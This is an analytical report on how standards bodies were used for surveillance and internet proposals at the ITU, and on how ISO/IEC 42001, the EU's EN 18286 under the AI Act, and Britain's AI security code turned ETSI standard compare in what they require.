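In September 2017 China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, asked ITU-T to start a standard on face recognition (*proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems*, 2017). In November Study Group 16, which then handled multimedia, registered a draft called *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The draft probably grew out of China Telecom's proposal.

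The draft became news in December 2019, when the Financial Times's *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked ITU documents. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. According to *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, a summary of the report in the trade publication Biometric Update, the facial-recognition draft would have required systems to store people's race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. Police can use such labels to search footage for a suspect by description, but also to pick out an ethnic minority, which is a serious worry given China's use of facial recognition against the Uighurs.

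ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) lists the uses that the draft suggested, including police checks on people in public places, recording staff attendance, and comparing a national list of fugitives with the local population. ITIF is an American think tank that opposes a larger role for governments in standards-setting. Neither account mentions any rule on consent, how long to keep images, or misuse. The draft may have had such rules, but only ITU members can read the full text to check.

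The drafters expected to finish by the end of 2019 and then use a fast approval procedure. But in March 2020 the ITU moved the draft to its traditional procedure, under which any government present can block a text. An ITU (2020) summary of the group's next meeting, in June and July, records that members debated several ways forward and reached no consensus. On 6 April 2021 nineteen European countries and the EU submitted a proposal to discontinue the draft, which the ITU lists under the working title *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The study group agreed to do so later that month. An ITU (2021) report by the group's chairman, a Huawei employee, calls the standard "controversial" without giving a reason.

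Less notorious surveillance standards went ahead. At the same April meeting, the group opened four new projects on visual surveillance and sent three finished texts for approval, on software-defined cameras, processing video close to the camera, and testing surveillance networks. The ITU had already adopted *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), which covers analysing large amounts of video to detect events and predict what will happen next. An ITU (2022) standard grades "intelligent" cameras on functions such as extracting features from a target and identifying behaviour. Chinese companies may not have sponsored all of these standards. Extracting features is also a step in recognising a face, so the Europeans may have removed the most alarming text without slowing the underlying technology much.

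### The sponsors' reasons and the critics' inferences

*Intelligent visual systems and services*, the work programme for the group concerned, gives practical reasons for the ITU's surveillance work, namely that industry had a strong need for standards and that ITU-T already had several series of them to maintain. Chinese companies could also argue that other standards bodies favoured their competitors. The Financial Times said European and North American companies dominate the IETF, IEEE and the mobile-phone body 3GPP. A 2018 report by the think tank New America, which Biometric Update quotes, traced China's interest in standards to a long-standing concern that it had no part in setting the internet's rules.

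Other motives are inferences, and some are better supported than others. The Financial Times wrote that the companies were trying to open up markets in the developing world. One of its sources, who worked closely with the ITU, said that proposed standards for smart street lights closely matched a ZTE product, which fits that explanation. ITIF goes further and argues that authoritarian governments prefer the ITU because their proposals meet less criticism there. Mehwish Ansari of the campaign group Article 19 said that ITU standards meetings had virtually no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection. This makes ITIF's argument plausible, but the lack of critics may not be why sponsors go to the ITU.

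ITIF also maintains that authoritarian countries do not push such proposals in other bodies, a claim that is harder to accept. The IEEE (2023) standard on face recognition systems began as a project in December 2020, while the ITU draft was stalled. IEEE describes the standard's contents as functional, performance and security requirements and does not mention privacy. SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, reports developing another IEEE standard with Alipay and two Chinese institutes, on detecting attempts to fool a system with a lifeless copy of a face. These projects show that Chinese companies were able and willing to work on the subject in an industry-led body, but they do not show that the ITU draft's sponsors moved their text to IEEE.

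It is doubtful that the backers of the facial recognition proposals passed over a stricter body in 2017. ISO and IEC were competent to set such standards, and in 2019 they published one on biometrics in video surveillance. Judging by the summary in iTeh Standards' *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*, it deals mainly with performance, such as where to place cameras and how large a watchlist can be before accuracy suffers. ISO and IEC addressed more of the safeguards only later, in *Design, development, use and maintenance of biometric identification systems* (2025), which covers the suitability of training data and automatic logging of a system's operation.

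The clearest contrast with the ITU text is a draft national standard on face data that a Chinese standards committee published on 23 April 2021, during the meeting at which the ITU dropped its own draft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation opened on draft Information Security Technology Face Recognition Data Security Requirements*, the Chinese standard would have required organisations to offer people a way to identify themselves without facial recognition. Going by the published accounts, the ITU text was less demanding. The companies had begun the ITU draft more than three years earlier, so the difference doesn't mean that they went abroad to escape the national rule.

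### Whether any country used the standards as policy

Much of the alarm in 2019 rested on the claim, which the Financial Times attributed to experts, that developing countries commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. One of those experts, Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, said African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. Neither the newspaper's opening report nor Biometric Update's summary names a country that had written an ITU surveillance standard into its law or purchasing rules.

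An ITU (2020) technical report, however, finds that developed countries use ITU-T standards more than developing countries do. Both claims can be true, since an equipment maker in a rich country may use hundreds of ITU standards voluntarily while a ministry in a poor one copies a few into regulation. But the finding weakens the view that the ITU mainly supplies rules to poor countries.

Governments also bought the technology without waiting for the standard. Uganda's purchase of Huawei cameras with facial recognition, mentioned by Biometric Update, took place while the ITU text was still a draft, so the text cannot have required the purchase or set its terms. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) argues that local demand in African countries helps drive the spread of such systems and has its own inertia. If so, better safeguards in an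 ITU text would have helped only where a buyer wrote them into the contract.

The abandoned draft bound nobody, and it is unclear whether the adopted surveillance standards bind anyone. The same uncertainty surrounds an older standard for deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic. The ITU approved it in 2012, with an option to inspect encrypted traffic and hardly any acknowledgement of the privacy risk. More than ten years later, ITIF conceded that it could not tell who used the standard.

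### New IP

The IETF maintains the Internet Protocol (IP), which defines the packets and addresses that separate networks use to exchange data. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology submitted *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) to the advisory group that helps plan ITU-T's work. The Internet Society's *Internet Way of Networking* (2020) describes their proposal that the ITU design a new network with a new system of protocols during its next study period. They suggested that the ITU's study groups open new lines of work to do this.

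The sponsors argued on technical grounds that the present network was designed for telephones and computers and would struggle with industrial sensors, satellites and holographic calls. If each new kind of network used its own protocols, complicated translators would have to connect them, whereas New IP would let different kinds of address work together. *Internet Evolution Approaches*, a set of slides (Badran, 2022), also lists "semantic addressing", in which an address carries meaning, for instance about a service, as well as a location.

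At first the ITU's groups were curious about New IP rather than hostile to it. An ITU (2019) statement invited all of them to comment. Study Group 16 replied in *LS/r on new IP, shaping future network* (2020) that work on holograms would be premature but that a new transport protocol might help deliver multimedia. By February 2020, Huawei and two Chinese operators had submitted a paper, *New IP potential standards in 2021* (2020), to another study group.

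The IETF replied at the end of March. Its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) disputes almost every point in the sponsors' account of the problem. Billions of small devices already ran on the existing protocols, the IETF had published advice on satellite links in 1999, and several of its working groups were already reducing delays. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so under any protocol a message that has to go out and come back within that time can reach a machine at most 100 kilometres away. The IETF also found a contradiction in the plan for addresses, because separate address systems with no common layer beneath them need the translators that the sponsors wanted to avoid.

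The IETF also objected to the venue. It holds the copyright in the IP specifications and controls changes to them, and its rules require anyone who wants to extend its protocols to discuss the extension with it first. It asked the ITU not to accept such proposals until that discussion had taken place, and promised to treat ITU technologies the same way. The IETF was protecting its own authority, but others with less at stake agreed with it. Hogewoning's *Do We Need a New IP?*, written for the organisation that hands out internet addresses in Europe, argued that the internet's evolution should be left to the IETF. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, also refused to support New IP, although operators are the ITU's traditional industry.

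Other opponents raised the fear of state control. The American industry association TIA warned in *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control* that governments could gain power over the internet, and ITIF argued that the design would make equipment vendors and state bodies its gatekeepers. The IETF objected in its letter to a "monolithic", top-down design that it said would create isolated networks, but it made neither of these arguments.

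### What the New IP record shows about motive

The sponsors plainly wanted a larger role for the ITU, because the full title of their submission proposed a "strategy transformation" for ITU-T. That resembles regime shifting more than a search for quick approval, but no defeat elsewhere preceded it. The IETF, the responsible body, had received no formal submission along these lines by March 2020, and Badran notes that the ITU focus group on networks for 2030, whose work the sponsors cited, had held no formal meetings at the IETF. The sponsors may have bypassed the IETF because they expected to lose there, or because they thought a wholesale redesign did not suit a body that improves its protocols piece by piece.

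*The Prototype of Decentralized Multilateral Co-Governing Post-IP Internet Architecture*, a Chinese research paper from June 2019, criticizes the "unilateralism" of the IP network and says the network can't satisfy most nations' wish to govern cyberspace jointly. Its authors include researchers at China Unicom, which also sponsored New IP. The paper shows that some Chinese engineers openly connected network design with the power of states. However, it describes a separate project, so it doesn't show whether Huawei went to the ITU for political reasons.

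A stricter body was available. The IETF had the expertise, anyone could take part, and it offered to discuss a submission. According to ITIF, the IETF also treats pervasive monitoring as an attack on privacy and has long declined to consider requirements for wiretapping. But it is hard to say that New IP demanded less for safety, because its sponsors never produced a text with requirements to compare. Even the IETF could not tell whether they meant to extend IP or replace it. The privacy case against New IP therefore depends on what a more centralised network would have made possible.

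Opponents stopped the proposal inside the ITU. According to ITIF, companies alerted the US government late in the process, and the United States, the EU and other countries then worked together against the proposal. ITIF also says that China had failed to win joint backing from the ITU's Asian members and got Malaysia to lead instead, and that China used technology projects to gain support in Africa. These are an opponent's claims, and the public ITU records cited here are not enough to confirm or refute them.

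In July 2020 Huawei brought a modified version of New IP to two ITU study groups as "Future Vertical Communications Networks". The Internet Society's *What is the “New IP” proposal?* describes this version as a response to feedback on the original. ETNO rejected it too. Later successors are difficult to identify because many engineers, including at the IETF, work on shorter delays and more flexible addressing, and a proposal on either subject may not be based on New IP.

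The ITU was not simply a lenient venue in either episode, because governments could stop a text once they objected. But they acted late both times, and campaigners rarely attended the drafting meetings. The larger dispute over what the ITU should do continues and is now relevant to its work on AI agents. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that on 7 November 2026, two days before the ITU's main conference opened in Doha, a group of African countries proposed changing how the ITU reviews its telecommunications treaty. That proposal would not by itself have given the ITU authority over internet protocols.

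## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's own AI standards

Both disputes at the ITU ended before either proposal could take effect. AI management standards allow a fuller test because two finished standards now cover many of the same topics. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and companies in many countries have bought audits against it. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, which adds detail to the quality-management rules in the EU's AI Act. If an ISO certificate satisfied European regulators, companies could ignore the European standard. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected CEN-CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which would then become a harmonised standard, but the Commission decided otherwise.

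### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security, and its requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10. Under clause 4, an organisation works out who has an interest in its AI systems, what those people need from it, and which parts of its work the management system will cover. This scope may be a single product or department. The certificate states the scope, and customers ought to read it, since a company can be certified for its document-search service but not for its hiring tool. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles.

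Clause 6 contains the important choices. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept. It then identifies risks, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and decides how to treat them. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and consider the findings in its risk assessment. It also sets objectives for its AI work and plans how to reach them.

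An annex lists 38 controls, such as checking data quality, keeping event logs and giving people a way to report harm. The organisation picks the controls it needs and checks the annex for any it has missed. It must record the result in a "statement of applicability" and justify each control it includes or leaves out. One accepted reason for leaving out a control is that the risk assessment found no need for it, so lenient risk criteria can also shorten the list of controls. Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

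Clauses 7 to 10 cover staff and documents, carrying out the plan, internal audits and correcting faults. An outside certification body audits the documents, then the practice. It usually issues a three-year certificate and returns every year. The certification body can refuse a company that never assessed its systems' impact or that dropped a control without giving a reason, but it has much less ground to refuse one that followed every step and accepted a serious risk to other people.

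### What Articles 9 and 17 require

The AI Act regulates products. Its main product rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system with thirteen elements. These include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, data management, the risk management system described in Article 9, monitoring after sale, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

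Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must allow for foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give the system's users the information they need. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. These duties continue throughout the system's life.

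Providers still have to use their judgement, because the Act allows a remaining risk if it is "acceptable". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects in its investigation *Bias baked in* that legislators left standards bodies to decide questions such as how much bias a system may have. The criticism is fair, but Article 9 at least specifies which harms a provider has to consider.

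### Why the Commission rejected the ISO standard

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, was at first fairly positive about international standards. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the standards under consideration "already partially cover" the proposed law's requirements and that planned European work would fill many of the gaps. A year later, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido and six colleagues), a brief on what the final Act needed, was more critical.

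Their main objection concerns the meaning of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so both a lost contract and an unexpected gain count as risks. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC found that international standards work tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and it considered this difference fundamental.

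In its brief, the JRC also objected that international standards often look at the organisation, while the Act needs standards that follow a product from its first design to its use by customers. Some contain only guidance, which cannot support a presumption of conformity, and many do not address generative AI. But the JRC thought that a European standard could borrow some of ISO/IEC 42001's technical and organisational clauses, and that ISO/IEC's work on transparency might provide a solid foundation.

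The European Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 specifically against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission attributed this decision to "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems.

The JRC's criticism is a little too sweeping when applied to ISO/IEC 42001, since a company must assess harm to individuals and society to get the certificate. However, the company only has to consider what it finds. Unlike Article 9, the standard doesn't require it to reduce a serious harm as far as technically feasible. This is probably a better reason to reject the standard than its definition of risk.

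Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can correctly reply that it was not written to prove that a product is safe. The international rules for certification companies forbid their clients to put a management-system mark on a product, in case buyers take it for approval of the product. But Article 17 also requires a management system, and the European Commission wanted one designed to keep products within the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that ISO/IEC 42001 is helpful for setting up AI management but has different goals and definitions.

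### EN 18286 and the draft on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap. *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements. The drafters contrast this with ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. A program that quickly screens out older job applicants might satisfy an employer but would be of poor quality under the draft's definition.

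The definitions of risk and harm come from prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's separate draft on risk management. Harm covers damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. To judge how severe a risk to fundamental rights is, a provider considers how many people it affects, whether they are under 18, and whether the harm is reversible. The provider may also consult those people, or groups that represent them, when it checks whether its safeguards work.

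The provider must plan separately for problems with the quality management system, such as a shortage of trained staff. The draft warns against confusing this planning with managing the risks of the AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 makes this confusion easier because a company can weigh its own losses and other people's injuries in the same assessment.

A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have less work to do to meet the European standard. Its drafters adapted several clauses on leadership, policy and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex sets out how the two standards correspond. The company could keep much of its paperwork but would have to rewrite its objectives to base them on the law.

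The draft also lets providers use international standards to meet the Act's requirements for the product, such as data quality, logging and human oversight. A provider may meet each requirement with a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a common specification from the Commission, another standard, or a technical solution of its own. Providers can therefore still choose among standards bodies, but a provider that relies on another standard or its own solution must justify the choice and give objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

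EN 18286 also has limits, because it too is a management system standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step on bias and "the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that a focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce.

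More specific limits would have to come from the committee's other projects. An overview given to the Council of the EU lists four other foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, with further ones planned on datasets, bias and computer vision.

### The dispute over joint work with ISO/IEC

European committees had often developed standards with ISO and IEC, but JTC 21 began to move away from this well before the open quarrel of 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO and IEC, because of the "specificities of the European context".

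A year later the drafts were badly late, and CEN-CENELEC's Technical Board intervened. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the board held back proposals for new projects, while acknowledging that some met market needs. In October the board asked a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed the committee to skip the final vote on any draft already approved at the public enquiry.

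Peter Brown, a standards specialist writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that the international committee responded by pausing parallel development with the Europeans. Brown says American participants supported the pause, while European experts were divided. Some feared that years of technical work would be wasted, and others wanted European standards to stay consistent with European law.

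Brown also presents the industry case against Europe-only standards. Companies that sell in several regions would have to meet different benchmarks, and start-ups could struggle most. This is a serious burden, though the overlap between the two management standards reduces it. Brown adds that Europe's national bodies vote in both the European and the international committees, while those outside Europe have no vote on European standards that affect their exporters. That complaint has some merit, but countries also have no vote on most foreign laws that their exporters have to obey.

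Brown also argues that companies and governments trust standards because of the consensus behind them, and that a small group working under pressure from the Commission would undermine that trust. This argument applies poorly to EN 18286, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that CEN-CENELEC held a formal vote on it, which closed on 11 June 2026. It may apply better to later standards if the committee uses the shortcut for them.

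Brown also warns that standards developed without open consensus could breach WTO guidelines, and that China might use Europe's arguments to promote its own standards. The EU has a reasonable defence on the first point, because trade law lets a government depart from an international standard that would not achieve a legitimate objective. A WTO panel is less certain to accept the protection of fundamental rights as such an objective than it is to accept health or safety. The second warning is harder to dismiss, because if Europe may write its own standards on the grounds that its law defines risk differently, other governments can change their definitions too.

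The weakest part of Brown's case is the claim that existing global standards would not undermine the Act. Brown would like the EU to check which existing standards satisfy each legal requirement before writing new ones. The Commission checked ISO/IEC 42001 in this way, and Brown does not address the differences it found.

The two sides did not separate completely. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, they had reached consensus on a joint European and international draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which was awaiting a ballot when prEN 18286 overtook it. The joint draft covers the logging of AI systems, where the meaning of risk matters less.

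JTC 21 knowingly wrote rules that differ from ISO's in order to match a law. This resembles strategic inconsistency, but there is no sign that JTC 21 was trying to force ISO to change its standard. The European rules are also more demanding than ISO's, whereas critics of forum shopping usually fear weaker rules.

### A hiring system under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells a program that ranks job applications. In a trial on 10,000 past applications, 2,000 of them from people over 50, the program shortlists 20% of the younger applicants and 12% of the older ones. At the younger group's rate, 400 older applicants would have reached the shortlist. Only 240 did, so 160 people lost a chance at an interview. (The numbers are invented, and equal rates would be the wrong yardstick if the groups differed in relevant qualifications. Assume that they don't.)

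The company thinks there is a 2% chance that it will have to pay €300,000 to settle a discrimination claim, an expected loss of €6,000. Retraining the program would cost €150,000.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company records the gap in its impact assessment and considers it alongside its other risks. If its criteria measure risk mainly by financial loss, it may class the gap as minor, mention it in the user manual and accept the remaining risk. An auditor who found the process complete could still recommend a certificate. A more careful company would write criteria that treat discrimination as unacceptable and would pay for the retraining, but both companies could hold the same certificate. European law forbids age discrimination in hiring, and a good auditor might ask how the company had taken that into account, but the audit assesses the management system and does not decide whether the product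 is legal.

The company has found a foreseeable risk to a fundamental right, so the AI Act requires it to reduce that risk through design as far as is technically feasible. If retraining would work, the €6,000 cost would probably not excuse the company from doing it, since Article 9 refers to technical feasibility without mentioning cost. The company would then have to test the new version against a threshold it had already set, tell employers about any remaining gap, and watch for that gap in use.

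| Point of comparison | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Those the company includes in its scope | Every high-risk system it puts on the EU market |
| What makes a risk unacceptable | The company's own criteria | The company's judgement, limited by the duty to protect health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Duty on finding the age gap | Assess it, consider it, and justify the choice of controls | Reduce it as far as is technically feasible |
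| Testing | As its chosen controls and plans provide | Before sale, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand |
| After sale | Monitoring under the company's own plan | Required monitoring, with serious incidents reported to the authorities |
| Who checks | A certification company, every year | The company itself for a hiring tool, though authorities can inspect |
| Consequence of failure | Loss of the certificate | Fines of up to 3% of turnover for a company this small, and possible removal from the market |

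The ISO route is stricter about outside checks. Under the European rules, providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as an important win for industry lobbyists. A company could declare that it meets EN 18286 without any outsider looking at its files, while an ISO certificate at least shows that an auditor visited. The European duties combined with an independent audit would protect job applicants best, but neither system guarantees both.

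### Missed deadlines and the delay to the Act

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The JRC attributed the early delays to difficulty agreeing on new projects and their scope. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the Commission found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

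Legislators responded by postponing the law's high-risk rules. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the Commission's original proposal, which tied the start of these rules to the readiness of standards. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for hiring tools and similar systems were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028.

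In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay because he or she believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and regards the changes as mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. People who want stricter rules have a different reason to object, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells its hiring program in November 2027 may therefore avoid the new duties for years.

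EN 18286 is the only requested standard to have taken legal effect so far. It did so on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it can now claim a presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The other standards, including the one on risk management, were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament. The hiring company could therefore use EN 18286 to organise its work, but it would have no harmonised standard for showing that it had dealt with the age gap as Article 9 requires.

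The European Commission could have filled such gaps with common specifications under Article 41, which providers may choose to follow where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission wrote that it was not planning any, although it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This weakens the idea that the threat of common specifications makes a slow committee work faster. JTC 21 missed two deadlines, and the companies that would have had to comply got more time.

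The missing European standards have deprived job applicants of more protection than any substitution of ISO/IEC 42001 for the European text. The missing standards were one of the reasons for a sixteen-month delay, whereas the Commission blocked the substitution. Nobody has shown that companies stalled the draft standards on purpose.

### Who writes the European standards

Large technology companies remained involved when the work moved from ISO to Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies.

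The European Commission, by contrast, cites a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. But it had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most of the participants.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each side counts consultants. The corporate share in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample falls to 38% without the consultancies, and some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Neither figure is reliable. The committee has over 1,000 experts, so the sample covers at most about a seventh of them, and it overrepresents people who advertise their work online. The questionnaire counted only the people who answered it.

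Headcounts also miss a good deal of influence. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands together and turned out to have the same line manager. Shrishak explained that drafting often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. However, Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC took part in work on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

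Hallensleben gave the clearest evidence of what large companies wanted. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that global firms have an interest in keeping European standards as close as possible to international ones, and that "many stakeholders" prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Firms could want similar standards simply because complying once costs less than complying twice. The preference for best practice is closer to a wish for weaker rules, though he did not attribute it to global companies alone.

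Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The EU's highest court has ruled that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission accepts this for finished standards but not for drafts or minutes, whose release it says would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

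### Who can use an ISO certificate instead

Many of the best-known certificate holders are large technology companies. Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Microsoft obtained one for its Copilot assistant. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, announced one in 2025. These announcements are a poor guide to the whole market, because small firms may get certified without issuing a press release. They show that companies with the resources to follow several standards still find this certification worth paying for.

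An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace the legal duties of a provider that sells a high-risk system in the EU. The provider doesn't have to use EN 18286, and it may offer its ISO documents as part of its evidence. But it would have to convince a regulator who can cite the Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable.

Until December 2027, however, that provider has no high-risk duties to meet for a hiring tool. An employer that wants some assurance today may accept an ISO certificate because it is available and familiar. The certificate can therefore temporarily replace the stricter route in the market, even though it has no such legal effect.

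CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft of EN 18286 for providers, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 also suits organisations that only use AI. An employer that buys a hiring program has fewer duties under the Act than the provider does. These include human oversight and following the provider's instructions, and the employer can use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise them. It isn't avoiding EN 18286 by doing so, because that standard is not meant for organisations that only use AI.

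Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to choose. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026 and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. The code cannot give a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament notes, and neither can an ISO certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification can compete most freely outside the EU and for systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. There, customers decide what they will accept, except where a law names a standard, as some American states have done. A company that wants the less demanding standard can choose it. That doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 a product of forum shopping, since its drafting began before the AI Act's requirements were settled. The closest thing to forum shopping was the later effort to keep Europe's standards close to international ones. For Article 17, that effort failed because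 the Commission controlled which standard would count.

Britain's national standards body, BSI, belongs to CEN and CENELEC and sells the European text as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). But the AI Act does not govern sales within Britain, so a British company with only British customers can use the European standard, the international one or neither.

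## The British AI security code that became an ETSI standard

The European Commission could keep ISO/IEC 42001 out of the AI Act because it decides which standards count under EU law. The British government has no such power outside Britain, so it took its advice on AI security to ETSI, where companies and public bodies take part directly. It wanted companies abroad to follow the advice and was not trying to escape a rule itself. ETSI published the advice as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December.

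### From a government code to a European Standard

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines with its American counterpart in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used the guidelines to draft a voluntary code, and sought comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024 through the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. DSIT planned to take the code to ETSI that September, but did not publish the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) until 31 January 2025.

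ETSI finished the technical specification on 15 April, about ten weeks later. It had a head start, because the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* page listed the specification's number before DSIT had submitted the code. National standards bodies then considered the text from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted it as a European Standard. The process took nearly 19 months from the first public draft, which is quick for a European standard, but most don't start from a finished text that a government has already consulted on.

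DSIT explained why it chose ETSI in the *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025). ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge, and usually works quickly. DSIT was also familiar with ETSI, since Britain had led earlier work there on the security of AI training data. An earlier DSIT code, the 2018 code for internet-connected consumer products, had already become an ETSI standard, and Britain later made some of its requirements law.

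Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question about this plan, 80% agreed with it and 11% did not. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. A few respondents asked DSIT to work in other standards bodies instead.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists many contributors to the standard, including ETSI's own committee on securing AI, British officials, other governments, companies, academics, and experts from CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC and the ITU. It does not mention consumer or civil-rights groups. It also refers to feedback from hundreds of organisations, but that figure covers the 2023 guidelines as well as the code. The consultation on the code drew 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations, including some trade bodies with many members. Only about five of the organisations that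 gave a location were headquartered in Europe outside Britain, which is rather few for a future European Standard.

### What changed between versions

The important changes came before the text reached ETSI, when DSIT revised its own draft.

| Subject | Draft of May 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training on AI security | Shall review the content at least every six months | Shall review it "regularly" |
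| Safeguards around a model's outputs | Shall provide them through non-AI components and processes | No such requirement; should make human oversight possible |
| Adversarial testing | Should include it in evaluations | Not mentioned; shall test before deployment |
| Return to a known good state after an attack | Shall be able to do it | Should be able to do it |
| New functions in a model | Shall tell users and let them opt out | Shall tell users about security updates |
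| Proof that model components are genuine | Should record digital fingerprints or signatures | Shall release digital fingerprints |
| A system's limits and likely failures | Should explain them to users | Shall explain them to users |
| Plan for security incidents | Shall create one | Shall create, test and maintain one |

DSIT also strengthened the code in some ways, adding a principle on disposing of old models and data and a requirement that systems withstand attacks. But the loss on non-AI safeguards, shown in the second row of the table, is serious. Such a safeguard might be an ordinary program that blocks any payment above £500, even if a faulty model approves it, and an auditor can test it in minutes.

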